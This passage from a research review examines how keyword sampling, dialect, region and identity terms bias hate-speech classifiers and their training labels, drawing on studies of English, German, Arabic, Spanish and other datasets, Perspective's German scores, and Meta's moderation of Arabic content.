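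Neither team tested a list of insults. Razo and Kübler deliberately chose non-abusive topic words, and Waseem and Hovy's list had hardly any slurs.

### What a list of slurs does to the labels

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, came closer to testing the effect of keyword sampling by comparing three English Twitter datasets whose creators used listed words differently. Davidson and colleagues chose tweets that contained Hatebase terms. Founta and colleagues used listed words only to boost a random sample. The tweets behind AbuseEval came mostly from searches for less loaded terms, such as "you are" and "gun control".

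Yin and Zubiaga counted how many posts contained at least one of 1,532 slurs from Hatebase or 298 swear words. They separated abuse, which is intentional or aimed at someone and includes hate speech, from language that is merely offensive. For the Davidson and Founta datasets, the abuse column contains only posts labelled hateful.

| Dataset | Listed word? | Abuse | Offensive | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
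| AbuseEval | Yes | 764 | 707 | 583 |
| AbuseEval | No | 2,163 | 1,006 | 8,877 |
| Davidson | Yes | 1,408 | 19,163 | 3,992 |
| Davidson | No | 22 | 27 | 171 |
| Founta | Yes | 2,673 | 23,755 | 5,517 |
| Founta | No | 2,292 | 3,395 | 62,364 |

Implicit abuse is almost absent from datasets built by searching for slurs. It makes up 74% of the abuse in AbuseEval and 46% in Founta, but only 1.5% in Davidson. A classifier trained on the Davidson tweets has 22 examples of hate speech without a slur to learn from.

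Yin and Zubiaga distinguish how often listed words appear in a dataset from how well they predict its labels. They measured predictiveness with a chi-squared statistic, which was 57,343 for Founta, 1,831 for AbuseEval and 619 for Davidson. This statistic grows with the size of the dataset, but dividing it by the number of posts and taking the square root gives a measure from 0 to 1 that ranks the datasets in the same order, at 0.76, 0.36 and 0.16. The Davidson figure is low partly because hardly any of its tweets lack a listed word, and partly because 3,992 harmless tweets contain one.

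Yin and Zubiaga use those harmless tweets to argue that sampling by slurs can sometimes help. When they trained the language model BERT on each dataset, the Davidson version wrongly flagged harmless tweets with listed words much less often than the other two. Its training data included thousands of such tweets, with labels that took account of context. They therefore recommend considering a slur search for a community that often uses reclaimed slurs, provided that the annotators label carefully and the builder adds enough implicit abuse. For most other purposes, they advise against starting with one.

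The argument is sensible, but the Davidson data probably make it look stronger than it is. Some of the 3,992 tweets contain only an ordinary word from Hatebase, such as "bird", and a classifier can learn that "bird" is usually harmless much more easily than it can learn to recognise a reclaimed slur. The three datasets also differ in size, definitions and annotators, so the better result cannot be credited to the search alone.

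All three versions were much more likely to miss harmful posts without a listed word than to flag harmless posts with one. Judging a list only by the false positives it causes therefore overlooks the likelier error.

### Topics and keywords in seven languages

Most of this evidence is in English. Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung (2020), in *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets*, examined eleven datasets in English, French, German, Arabic, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian. They wanted to measure, without using the labels, how closely a dataset's topics follow the keywords used to collect it.

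A program first sorts the vocabulary of a dataset into topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts. Each word also has a position in a numerical map of meanings, so a second program can score the similarity of any two words, with 1 for identical words. For a set *T* of topics with *n* words each, and a list of *m* keywords, the two measures are:

- *B*₁ = (1 / |*T*|) Σᵢ [(1 / *nm*) Σⱼ Σₖ sim(*w*ⱼ, *k*ₖ)]
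- *B*₂ = (1 / |*T*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ,ₖ sim(*w*ⱼ, *k*ₖ)

Here *w*ⱼ is a word in topic *i*, *k*ₖ is a keyword and |*T*| is the number of topics. *B*₁ averages the similarity of every topic word to every keyword. *B*₂ takes only the closest match in each topic, then averages those.

Take an invented dataset with the keywords "migrant" and "invasion" and two topics:

| Topic word | Similarity to "migrant" | Similarity to "invasion" |
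|---|---|---|
| "migrant" (topic 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| "border" (topic 1) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "match" (topic 2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "goal" (topic 2) | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The four similarities average 0.6 in topic 1 and 0.1 in topic 2, so *B*₁ is 0.35. The highest similarities in the two topics are 1.0 and 0.2, so *B*₂ is 0.6. A dataset with more topics like football would score lower on both.

In the real datasets, the topics often repeated the search terms. A German dataset of 469 tweets, collected with ten keywords about the refugee crisis, had a topic made up of "rapefugees", "asylum seekers" and "Merkel". Topics in the European languages were often about immigrants and refugees, while those in Arabic and Indonesian reflected other religious and social disputes. An Arabic dataset drawn from the accounts of Syrian and Lebanese politicians was less closely tied to keywords, though Ousidhoum and colleagues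 warned that it might reflect the style of those accounts instead.

The scores are harder to interpret. In French, *B*₁ was 0.34 with two topics, 0.21 with seven and 0.37 with a hundred. For two datasets, one English and one Arabic, the researchers replaced a general keyword list with the terms the builders had used, and the scores changed by no more than 0.03. They took this as a sign that datasets in each language resemble one another. It could also mean that the measures are not sensitive enough to detect whether a dataset follows a particular list.

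Ousidhoum and colleagues intended the measures to warn of false positives, but they did not train a classifier to test whether high scores predict them, and they had no purely random sample for comparison. A builder can still use *B*₁ and *B*₂ after each round of searching to check whether the new posts cover new subjects. The check takes little effort, which helps in a language with few annotators.

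### An English and a German dataset

In *Investigating Multilingual Abusive Language Detection*, Steimel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method that works in English can be reused in German. They used the Waseem and Hovy tweets for English and 5,009 tweets from a 2018 competition for German. About a third of each dataset was abusive.

Despite this similarity, the best settings differed. The type of classifier that did best in English scored 80.5 there but only 59.5 in German, where another type did best with 72.0. Rebalancing the training examples to offset the shortage of abusive ones raised the English score from 72.5 to 77.9, but every rebalancing method lowered the German score. Someone building a German classifier could not have relied on the English results, though the languages may not be the cause of the differences, since the datasets also differed in size, collection and labelling.

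Steimel and colleagues also had a program sort each dataset into two topics and checked whether these matched the abusive and harmless labels. The match was barely better than chance in both languages, so they concluded that their classifiers had learned abuse rather than topics. This appears to contradict the football test, which used the same English dataset.

The football test is the better evidence. A program that must divide the English tweets into just two topics may well separate Islam from sexism, and both topics include abusive and harmless tweets. That split would not reveal that "announcer" occurs almost only in abusive ones. The competition's German dataset may also have had less topic bias to find, since its builders, according to Wiegand and colleagues, added posts to balance misleading words.

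Topic bias is a particular problem when a classifier for a new language is built from an existing dataset in another. The review *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024) lists topic, authorship and collection period among the biases that can make such transfer fail. If the original dataset is mostly about refugees and abuse in the new language is mostly about local politics, the classifier will have learned the wrong subject as well as the wrong words.

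### Tests on later posts

Time offers another way to expose accidental clues. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, trained classifiers on the older posts in five datasets and tested them on the newest ones. They compared the results with the usual random division into training and test posts:

| Dataset | Collected with | Period | Change in F1 |
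|---|---|---|---|
| English (Waseem and Hovy) | Search terms | 33 months | −16.9 |
| Italian, on immigrants, Roma and Muslims | Neutral keywords | 26 months | −9.7 |
| Spanish hate speech | Random tweets filtered by word lists | 10 months | −0.8 |
| Chinese sexism | Keywords | 8 years | −0.7 |
| English (Founta) | Boosted random sampling | 10 days | −0.5 |

The large English drop confirms that ordinary test scores on the Waseem and Hovy dataset are too high. The other results in the table give less support to a simple rule that keyword sampling causes such drops. The Founta tweets span only ten days, which leaves little time for subjects to change, and the Chinese dataset remained stable over eight years even though it was collected with a keyword search. Jin and colleagues suggest that it may have been more stable because it covers only sexism.

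*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) found that English classifiers trained on several datasets were more robust than those trained on the best single dataset, even with the same amount of data. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), larger models did better on unfamiliar English datasets, but one of the classifiers still tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration.

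Meanwhile, dataset builders continued to search by keyword. The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) counts more than 40 datasets as keyword-based, including at least 19 published from 2020 on.

### Keyword and random samples side by side

The clearest comparison outside English is *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which studied how people mention gender in YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, in languages including Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Igbo. For each country, the researchers drew 1,500 comments by keyword, 1,500 at random and 200 that contained no keyword. The same three local annotators labelled all the comments from a country, so its samples did not differ in source or labelling.

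As the researchers wanted, the keyword samples contained a larger share of comments about gender, 66% compared with 24% to 35% in the random samples. But those comments were also more negative. Among the random comments about gender on which annotators agreed, 18% were negative, a category that includes stereotypes as well as abuse. The published totals imply that about 58% were negative among the remaining comments, nearly nine-tenths of which came from the keyword search.

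Part of this gap arises because Koch and colleagues took at most 20 comments for each keyword, so a rare slur could supply as many comments as a common pronoun. Their list was also much milder than a list of insults, since it included pronouns, family roles and words of support.

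## Dialects and regional varieties

A seed list also affects whose language the training data contains. If one community uses a listed word casually, a search for it returns many of that community's harmless posts, and annotators who don't know the usage may label them offensive. A classifier trained on those labels can then be biased against the community's dialect. The best evidence of such bias comes from American English. In other languages, researchers have more often measured which countries a dataset covers than how often a classifier wrongly flags posts by people from those countries.

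### Two English studies in 2019

Many Black Americans, and some other people, use African American English, a variety with its own vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. In it, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

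They then trained classifiers on two sets of English tweets, the 2017 dataset collected with Hatebase terms and the mostly random dataset by Founta and colleagues. They sorted the test tweets by dialect with a program that had learned which words are typical of Black neighbourhoods in the United States and which are typical of white ones. English typical of the white neighbourhoods is called "white-aligned".

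| Training data | Classifier's error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase terms | Wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Hatebase terms | Wrongly called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Mostly random | Wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first row shows that, of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier called 46.3% offensive. These figures are close to false positive rates, though some of the tweets that annotators had not called offensive or abusive were hateful or spam. The second row shows the opposite error, which favoured white-aligned tweets.

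Overall accuracy would not have shown this. The first classifier was correct on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the white-aligned ones, presumably because annotators had labelled most of the former offensive, so guessing "offensive" was usually correct.

The error rates are also measured against the annotators' labels, which may be biased. In the Hatebase dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". If annotators mislabelled harmless tweets in the dialect, the classifier's matching errors were counted as correct, and its real false positive rate was higher than 46%.

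Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple classifiers on five English datasets and ran them on tweets by other users. They used the same dialect program, but selected users whose tweets as a whole closely matched one group's language. They then drew repeated random samples from the resulting 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets.

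| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset, Hatebase terms | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2017 dataset, Hatebase terms | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Founta, mostly random | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Founta, mostly random | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Waseem and Hovy, 17 search terms | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem, same search, labelled by activists | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% |
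| Golbeck, ten keywords | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |

Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the table gives flagging rates, and some flags may be correct. But there is no obvious reason why Black users would post more than twice as much hate speech. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more of it, since white people often direct racism at Black Americans.

### Tweets that share a keyword

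One group may more often use words that a classifier has learned to flag. Davidson and colleagues checked this for two words. A form of the n-word ending in "a", which Black Americans typically use without hostility, appeared in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. "Bitch" appeared in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones. They then compared only tweets that contained the same word.

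Among tweets containing the n-word, most of the gap disappeared. The classifier trained on the Hatebase dataset flagged 99.6% of the black-aligned tweets and 99.2% of the white-aligned ones as either hateful or offensive. It labeled the white-aligned tweets hateful somewhat more often (64.5%, against 57.8%), which is a sensible direction for the difference. Among tweets containing "bitch", both this classifier and the one trained on the Founta data flagged nearly all tweets, but the Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones.

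These classifiers flagged a word regardless of who used it. One group used it fifteen times as often, so the classifiers treated speakers of that group's dialect worse without needing to detect the dialect.

The two words explain only part of the difference. Even if the Hatebase classifier flagged every tweet containing either word and would otherwise have flagged none of them, the words would account for at most 3.3 points of the 13.8-percentage-point gap between the groups for hate speech and offensive language combined. At least three quarters of the gap must come from other words, or from a real difference in how much abuse the tweets contain.

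In at least one dataset, dialect bias looks very much like a bias against swearing that falls on a particular group. In *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) used a program to sort the words of 75,023 tweets from the Founta data into 30 topics. Only two topics were strongly associated with tweets labelled abusive or hateful, and both consisted largely of swear words. One of them, which included "ass" and "bitch", was also strongly associated with African American English. This topic was expected to make up more than half of the text of a tweet that was 80% likely to be in the dialect. One typical tweet complained about "ole dusty \*ss mississippi", which is rude about a state but hardly abusive.

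All of these comparisons share a weakness. The dialect program works from words, so a swear word may lead it to classify a tweet as African American English and also lead an annotator to call the tweet offensive. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by running their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey. The Hatebase classifier rated tweets by Black authors as offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors (20.0% and 13.5%). When they divided tweets by dialect, the ratio was about 2.1. If the classifiers react to wording, the gap should be smaller by race than by dialect, because many Black Americans tweet in the dialect only sometimes or not at all.

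### How much of this comes from the list

Davidson and colleagues trace part of the bias to Hatebase. The search for the 2017 dataset started with about a thousand Hatebase terms, but some were far more common on Twitter than others. Several of the common ones were typical of African American English, so the search collected a disproportionate number of tweets in that dialect. Many of those tweets also contained the n-word or "bitch", and annotators often labelled them offensive.

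The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by training a second classifier on tweets collected another way and labelled by the same people. The Founta data, which was mostly sampled at random, provides a rough check. The classifier trained on it shows a gap of 14.8 points when abusive and hateful flags are combined, slightly more than the 13.8 for the Hatebase data. A large gap can therefore occur even when tweets aren't collected mainly by searching for slurs. Word lists may still contribute to the gap, since the Founta dataset's builders used them to find many of the harmful examples.

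Using expert annotators did not remove the problem either. For one of the five datasets, feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets from Waseem and Hovy's search, and the resulting classifier marked black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. But it marked few tweets as sexist in either group, so the difference was only about one tweet in a hundred.

### Equally harmful groups, unequal errors

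In an invented example that separates the two causes of such a gap, two groups each write 10,100 posts, of which 100 are harmful. A listed word appears in 10% of Group A's harmless posts, where it is a greeting among friends, and in 2% of Group B's. The classifier flags 80% of harmful posts, 80% of harmless posts that contain the word, and 1% of harmless posts that don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
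|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts with the word | 1,000 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Harmless posts without the word | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 98 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Harmful posts flagged | 80 | 80 |

A harmless post from group A is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one from the other group, even though the classifier treats each kind of post the same way in both groups and has a recall of 80% for both.

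Let *u* be the share of a group's harmless posts that contain the word. If the classifier flags a share *a* of harmless posts with the word and *b* of those without it, the groups' false positive rates differ by (*u*₁ − *u*₂)(*a* − *b*). In the example, the difference is 0.08 × 0.79, or 6.3 percentage points. A builder can't change *u*, which depends on how people talk, but can lower *a* with better labels and more harmless examples. If the classifier flagged only 20% of harmless posts with the word, the false positive rates would be 2.9% and 1.4%.

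The biased classifier in this example can also mislead researchers who use it to measure abuse. It flags 970 posts from group A and 338 from group B, so they would conclude that group A is almost three times as abusive.

### Telling annotators the dialect

To find out whether annotators judged the dialect harshly because they did not recognise it, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of online workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw the program's guess at its dialect. A third was told the author's likely race, such as that a tweet in African American English probably came from a Black user. Five workers from each group judged every tweet. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

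| What annotators saw | "Offensive to you" | "Could offend anyone" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to think a tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race clearly changed whether they found it offensive themselves.

The effect is large enough to matter when a classifier is trained on thousands of such labels, but its cause is unclear. Besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words, including the n-word, are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have learned from this, while others may have just followed the hint or tried not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, so the experiment doesn't show how Black annotators would have labeled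 the same text.

In a 2022 study of English posts, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. Unfamiliarity with a dialect is therefore probably not the only reason for the harsher labels.

A builder outside the United States can easily tell annotators where a post comes from. But labeling a post "northern Nigeria" would help an annotator interpret *aboki* only if they already knew what the word means there.

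### Age, gender, country and race in five languages

In 2020, another team assembled hate speech datasets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish and looked for gaps between groups of authors. They estimated each author's age, gender, country and race from profile information, including photographs, rather than from the wording of the tweets, which avoids the circularity in the dialect program. In English, however, two types of words that Davidson and colleagues had associated with Black users were more strongly correlated with white users.

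They measured the gaps by taking the difference between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, ignoring the sign, and adding the differences up. With two groups, the sum equals the distance between their rates. If one group's rate is 12%, the other's is 4% and the overall rate is 6%, the sum is 6 + 2, or 8 points. These are the sums, in percentage points, for a recurrent neural network, a type of classifier that reads a post word by word:

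| Language | Age | Gender | Country | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| Italian | 18.5 | 7.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Polish | 8.9 | 3.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Portuguese | 4.5 | 8.3 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Spanish | 8.3 | 3.9 | 11.3 | 0.4 |

The team left out country and race for Italian and Polish because nearly all the authors fell into the same category.

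Many of these figures depend on the type of classifier. For country in Portuguese, the sum was 0.4 with this classifier and 12.2 with another. The age gap in Italian is more believable, because it stayed between 18 and 22 points with three types of classifier, and the country gap in Spanish stayed between 8 and 16. A fourth type, based on BERT, often had the smallest gaps, but in most of the languages it was barely better than guessing, and random guessing would produce little or no gap between groups.

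The measure doesn't show which group fared worse, and the estimates of age and race from photographs contain errors. The team did not trace any gap to how the tweets were collected. Still, the Spanish result is one of the few measurements outside English that suggest a classifier's false positives vary with the author's country.

### One language, several countries

The same Spanish word can have different meanings in different countries. *Fregar* means "to scrub" in Spain, where telling a woman to go and scrub can be misogynistic, but the word has no such overtone in Ecuador. *From Languages to Geographies* takes this example from work by Castillo-López and colleagues, who built a set of tweets about immigrants in several varieties of Spanish. They found that classifiers performed worse when their training data left out the variety they were tested on. This result describes overall performance,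 so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from false positives and how much from missed hate speech.

A classifier trained on tweets from Spain might flag an Ecuadorean who writes *fregar* in its everyday sense of annoying somebody, and miss local insults that were not in its training data. English has the same problem, since "P\*ki" is a slur in Britain but a neutral abbreviation in Pakistan.

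In *Exploring Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Rioplatense Spanish*, Pérez, Miguel and Cotik compared three language models with a classifier trained for the task. Rioplatense is the variety spoken around Buenos Aires and Montevideo. The experiments tested only how well each system handles that variety, so they can't show whether its speakers fare worse than other Spanish speakers.

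A classifier's coverage of each country depends on where its training posts come from, which dataset builders seldom report. *From Languages to Geographies* estimated this for Twitter datasets in three languages, using location tags on tweets and users' profile locations. It could assign a country to 50,116 English tweets, 247,408 Arabic ones and 13,273 Spanish ones. Most users writing in English were from the United States or Britain, most writing in Arabic were from Jordan, and most writing in Spanish were from Chile or Spain. Relative to their numbers, the datasets underrepresented English speakers in India, Nigeria and Pakistan; Arabic speakers in Egypt, Algeria and Iraq; and Spanish speakers in Colombia, Venezuela and Peru.

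The causes of the geographic skew differ by language. In English, the mix of countries in the datasets closely matched the mix on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.99, so the skew came largely from the choice of platform. The correlation was 0.43 in Spanish and only 0.21 in Arabic, mainly because dataset builders deliberately concentrated on particular places. Jordan dominates the Arabic data because the largest dataset was built by selecting users located there, and Chile is prominent in the Spanish data because one team searched with Chilean words.

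The Chilean case clearly shows how a seed list determines whose language enters a dataset. Using such a list was sensible here because the team wanted Chilean data, and *From Languages to Geographies* recommends local seed words as one way to build a dataset for a particular country. The problem arises when someone trains a classifier on that dataset and presents it as a classifier for Spanish in general.

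The estimates cover only 8% of the posts in the English datasets, 52% in Arabic and 27% in Spanish, and people in some countries may be less willing to share their location. The estimates also do not directly measure errors. Examples such as *fregar* support the inference that posts from under-represented countries produce more false positives, but the study included no classifier test to check it.

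Annotators can also come from a different country than the people whose posts they label. About 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled the English tweets in the Founta dataset were in Venezuela. Roughly two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic datasets reported the origins of both posts and annotators, and those origins at least partly matched. None of the English datasets reported both.

People who build Arabic classifiers may pay more attention to dialect because a Syrian annotator may not understand a Moroccan post at all. An American reading a Nigerian tweet in English will probably understand most of it and may not notice what they missed. Mubarak and colleagues' later method finds offensive Arabic tweets without a slur list, so it doesn't start from one country's insults. But a test of dialect bias would still need harmless posts from each dialect, labelled by people who speak it.

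### Perspective and German

The same system can also treat whole languages differently. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared Perspective's scores for 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. The difference suggested that something was wrong, although it would not affect a typical tweet, because both medians are far below the thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 that users of the service generally apply.

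To check whether German speakers are ruder on Twitter, Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German and Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the German originals typically scored 0.085 higher than their translations, while the Italian originals scored 0.006 lower. Machine translation can soften insults, but that would explain the difference only if it softened German and not Italian. On average, a moderator using Perspective would act on four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

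Over 10% of the German scores also took one of ten values, exact to eight decimal places, while scores in other languages were spread out smoothly. Umlauts were not responsible, since these repeated values appeared even in German tweets without any special letters, and Swedish tweets, which also contain letters such as *ä* and *ö*, showed no such pattern.

Nogara and colleagues then looked for words that might cause the spikes. They trained two classifiers to tell the affected tweets from the rest, and neither did better than guessing. The words most typical of the affected tweets were ordinary, such as *nicht* ("not") and *sie* ("she" or "they"), and tweets without them had the same spikes. A seed list is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Perspective's developers trained it on millions of comments from sites such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, and the pattern looks more like a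 technical fault in the German scores than an effect of training on German insults.

The finding matters to anyone who uses one threshold for several languages. Earlier researchers had used Perspective to compare countries, and one team reported that German and Portuguese messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones. At least part of the difference between German and English could have come from Perspective itself.

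Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, gives 31 December as its last day in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers updated the model without numbering its versions or disclosing the changes. The German scores from 2022 and 2023 therefore can't be matched to a known version, and nobody outside Google will be able to repeat the test after the shutdown.

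### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

Outsiders can rarely measure dialect bias on a large platform, because they don't see the posts the company removes. A limited exception is a review that the consultancy BSR carried out for Meta and published in September 2022. It covered Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021.

BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta's systems also proactively detected potentially violating posts at much higher rates in Arabic. One likely reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR found several kinds of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

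Meta did not always send Palestinian posts to reviewers who understood Palestinian Arabic, and BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for that dialect. The dialect was less common in the training data, and the labels came from past decisions by reviewers, including some who had misunderstood it. Sap and colleagues described labels affecting classifiers in the same way in English. BSR relied on internal evidence and did not publish false positive rates by dialect, so others can't check its conclusion.

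A word list caused one of the errors. A contractor added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a list of blocked terms after finding it in a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, an armed group. Instagram then hid the hashtag from search results, although most people used it for the mosque in Jerusalem. The list of blocked terms acted on posts directly. BSR did not trace the wider gap between Arabic and Hebrew to a seed list used to collect training data.

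BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out ten and parts of four more, said it would study whether six were feasible, and declined one. Its commitments included continuing to develop classifiers for Hebrew.

### The word "shaheed"

Meta's treatment of the Arabic word *shaheed* became a separate dispute. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of crime, for those who die in accidents, and as a first name. Meta banned praise for people on its list of dangerous individuals, and it treated calling one of them *shaheed* as praise, whatever else the post said. A news report or an academic discussion could therefore break the rule.

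In March 2024, the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation, advised the company to end the presumption. The Board said the word had led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. It thought the rule disproportionately affected Arabic speakers and Muslims, many of whom use the word in other languages.

The number of removals does not measure the error rate, because some of the posts did glorify killers and the Board did not estimate how many of the rest were harmless. The problem also began with a presumption that people at Meta wrote into the rules, not with a seed list. But BSR noted that reviewers' decisions can become training labels, and a classifier trained on decisions made under this rule would probably learn to treat *shaheed* as a sign of a violation.

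The Board proposed removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a signal of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent to use one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. In July 2024, Meta agreed to stop removing posts for the word alone. It said its own assessment had found that the Board's approach caught the most potentially harmful content without disproportionately affecting speech.

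## Identity terms and reclaimed slurs

A classifier can learn to treat the ordinary name of a group much like a swear word. If most of the training posts that contain "gay" are labeled "harmful", the word predicts the label, and the classifier may flag people for saying they are gay. Slurs are harder to handle because the people they target use them too, sometimes with affection and sometimes to describe abuse they have received.

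### How "gay" came to predict toxicity

Researchers at Jigsaw found that early versions of their toxicity classifier gave very high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 English comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments.

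These two figures can be used to estimate how many of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The estimate is the share of toxic comments that contain the word (3%), multiplied by the toxic share of all comments and divided by the share of all comments that contain the word (0.5%). In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If that also holds for the training data, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3 / 0.5). A program that labelled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would then be right more often than not.

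| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| "queer" | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| "homosexual" | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| "Muslim" | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| "black" | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| "atheist" | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| "bisexual" | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

"Bisexual" is an exception because comments containing it were toxic less often than average, yet it had one of the highest false positive rates in the researchers' tests. Only about 40 training comments contained the word, so the classifier probably treated it like words with related meanings, such as "gay". A builder who looks only at word counts would not expect this error.

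Jigsaw gave more examples in slides about the problem, with scores from 0 to 1. An announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival was starting that day scored 0.82, and a definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46. At the thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 that people generally use, a moderation system would flag the announcement but not the definition, which falls just below that range.

### Adding harmless examples

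To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", and filled them with many identity terms. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because the sentences for each term differ only in the term itself, any difference in error rates comes from the term.

To correct this, they added harmless text containing the worst-affected terms until the toxic share for each term matched the share for the whole dataset, *p*. If *n* comments contain a term and *t* of them are toxic, this takes *t* / *p* − *n* new examples. By the estimates above, "gay" appeared in about 640 comments, 370 of them toxic, so that term alone needed roughly 3,200 new examples. The researchers took the text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and a check of 1,000 extracts confirmed this for 99.5%. They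 also matched the new examples to the existing comments by length. Toxic comments tend to be short, so if all the new examples had been long, "gay" in a short comment would still have predicted toxicity.

They added 4,620 examples in all, less than 4% of the original data. As a control, they trained another version with 4,620 random extracts from Wikipedia. They trained each version ten times and measured how unevenly it treated the terms, by adding up the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate. (The team that studied authors' age, gender, country and race in five languages used the same kind of sum.)

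| Training data | Unevenness in false positive rates | Unevenness in rates of missed toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.1 | 36.7 |
| With random Wikipedia text | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| With harmless examples of the terms | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The sums are too large to come from a single classifier with the researchers' 51 terms, so they presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the remedy and about 10 after it. Performance on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed.

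This result is convincing because the control showed that extra text by itself did nothing. But about 70% of the unevenness in false positives remained, and the method helps only with terms that somebody thinks to check. Template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) addressed that weakness with a large test set of real online comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identities.

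The remedy needs almost no labelling, so people building classifiers for other languages could copy it if they have enough harmless text about the group. A language with a small Wikipedia may not have 3,200 usable passages that mention gay people.

### What a seed list does to a group's name

A seed list of insults can create a similar imbalance even where people mostly mention a group in passing. Suppose 10,000 posts on a platform name a religious minority, and 200 of them, or 2%, attack it. The list matches 100 of the attacks and 98 of the 9,800 harmless mentions, perhaps because the writers were swearing about something else. In the resulting sample, 198 posts name the minority, and 51% of them are attacks. The name is therefore a much stronger sign of harm in the training data than on the platform.

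Some lists, including the one in *NaijaHate*, also contain the names of groups. Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) included group names in *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali* to find hateful and offensive tweets that contained no abusive words. Hatebase had no Bengali list, so they compiled 74 terms, including slurs and the names of communities that people often attack.

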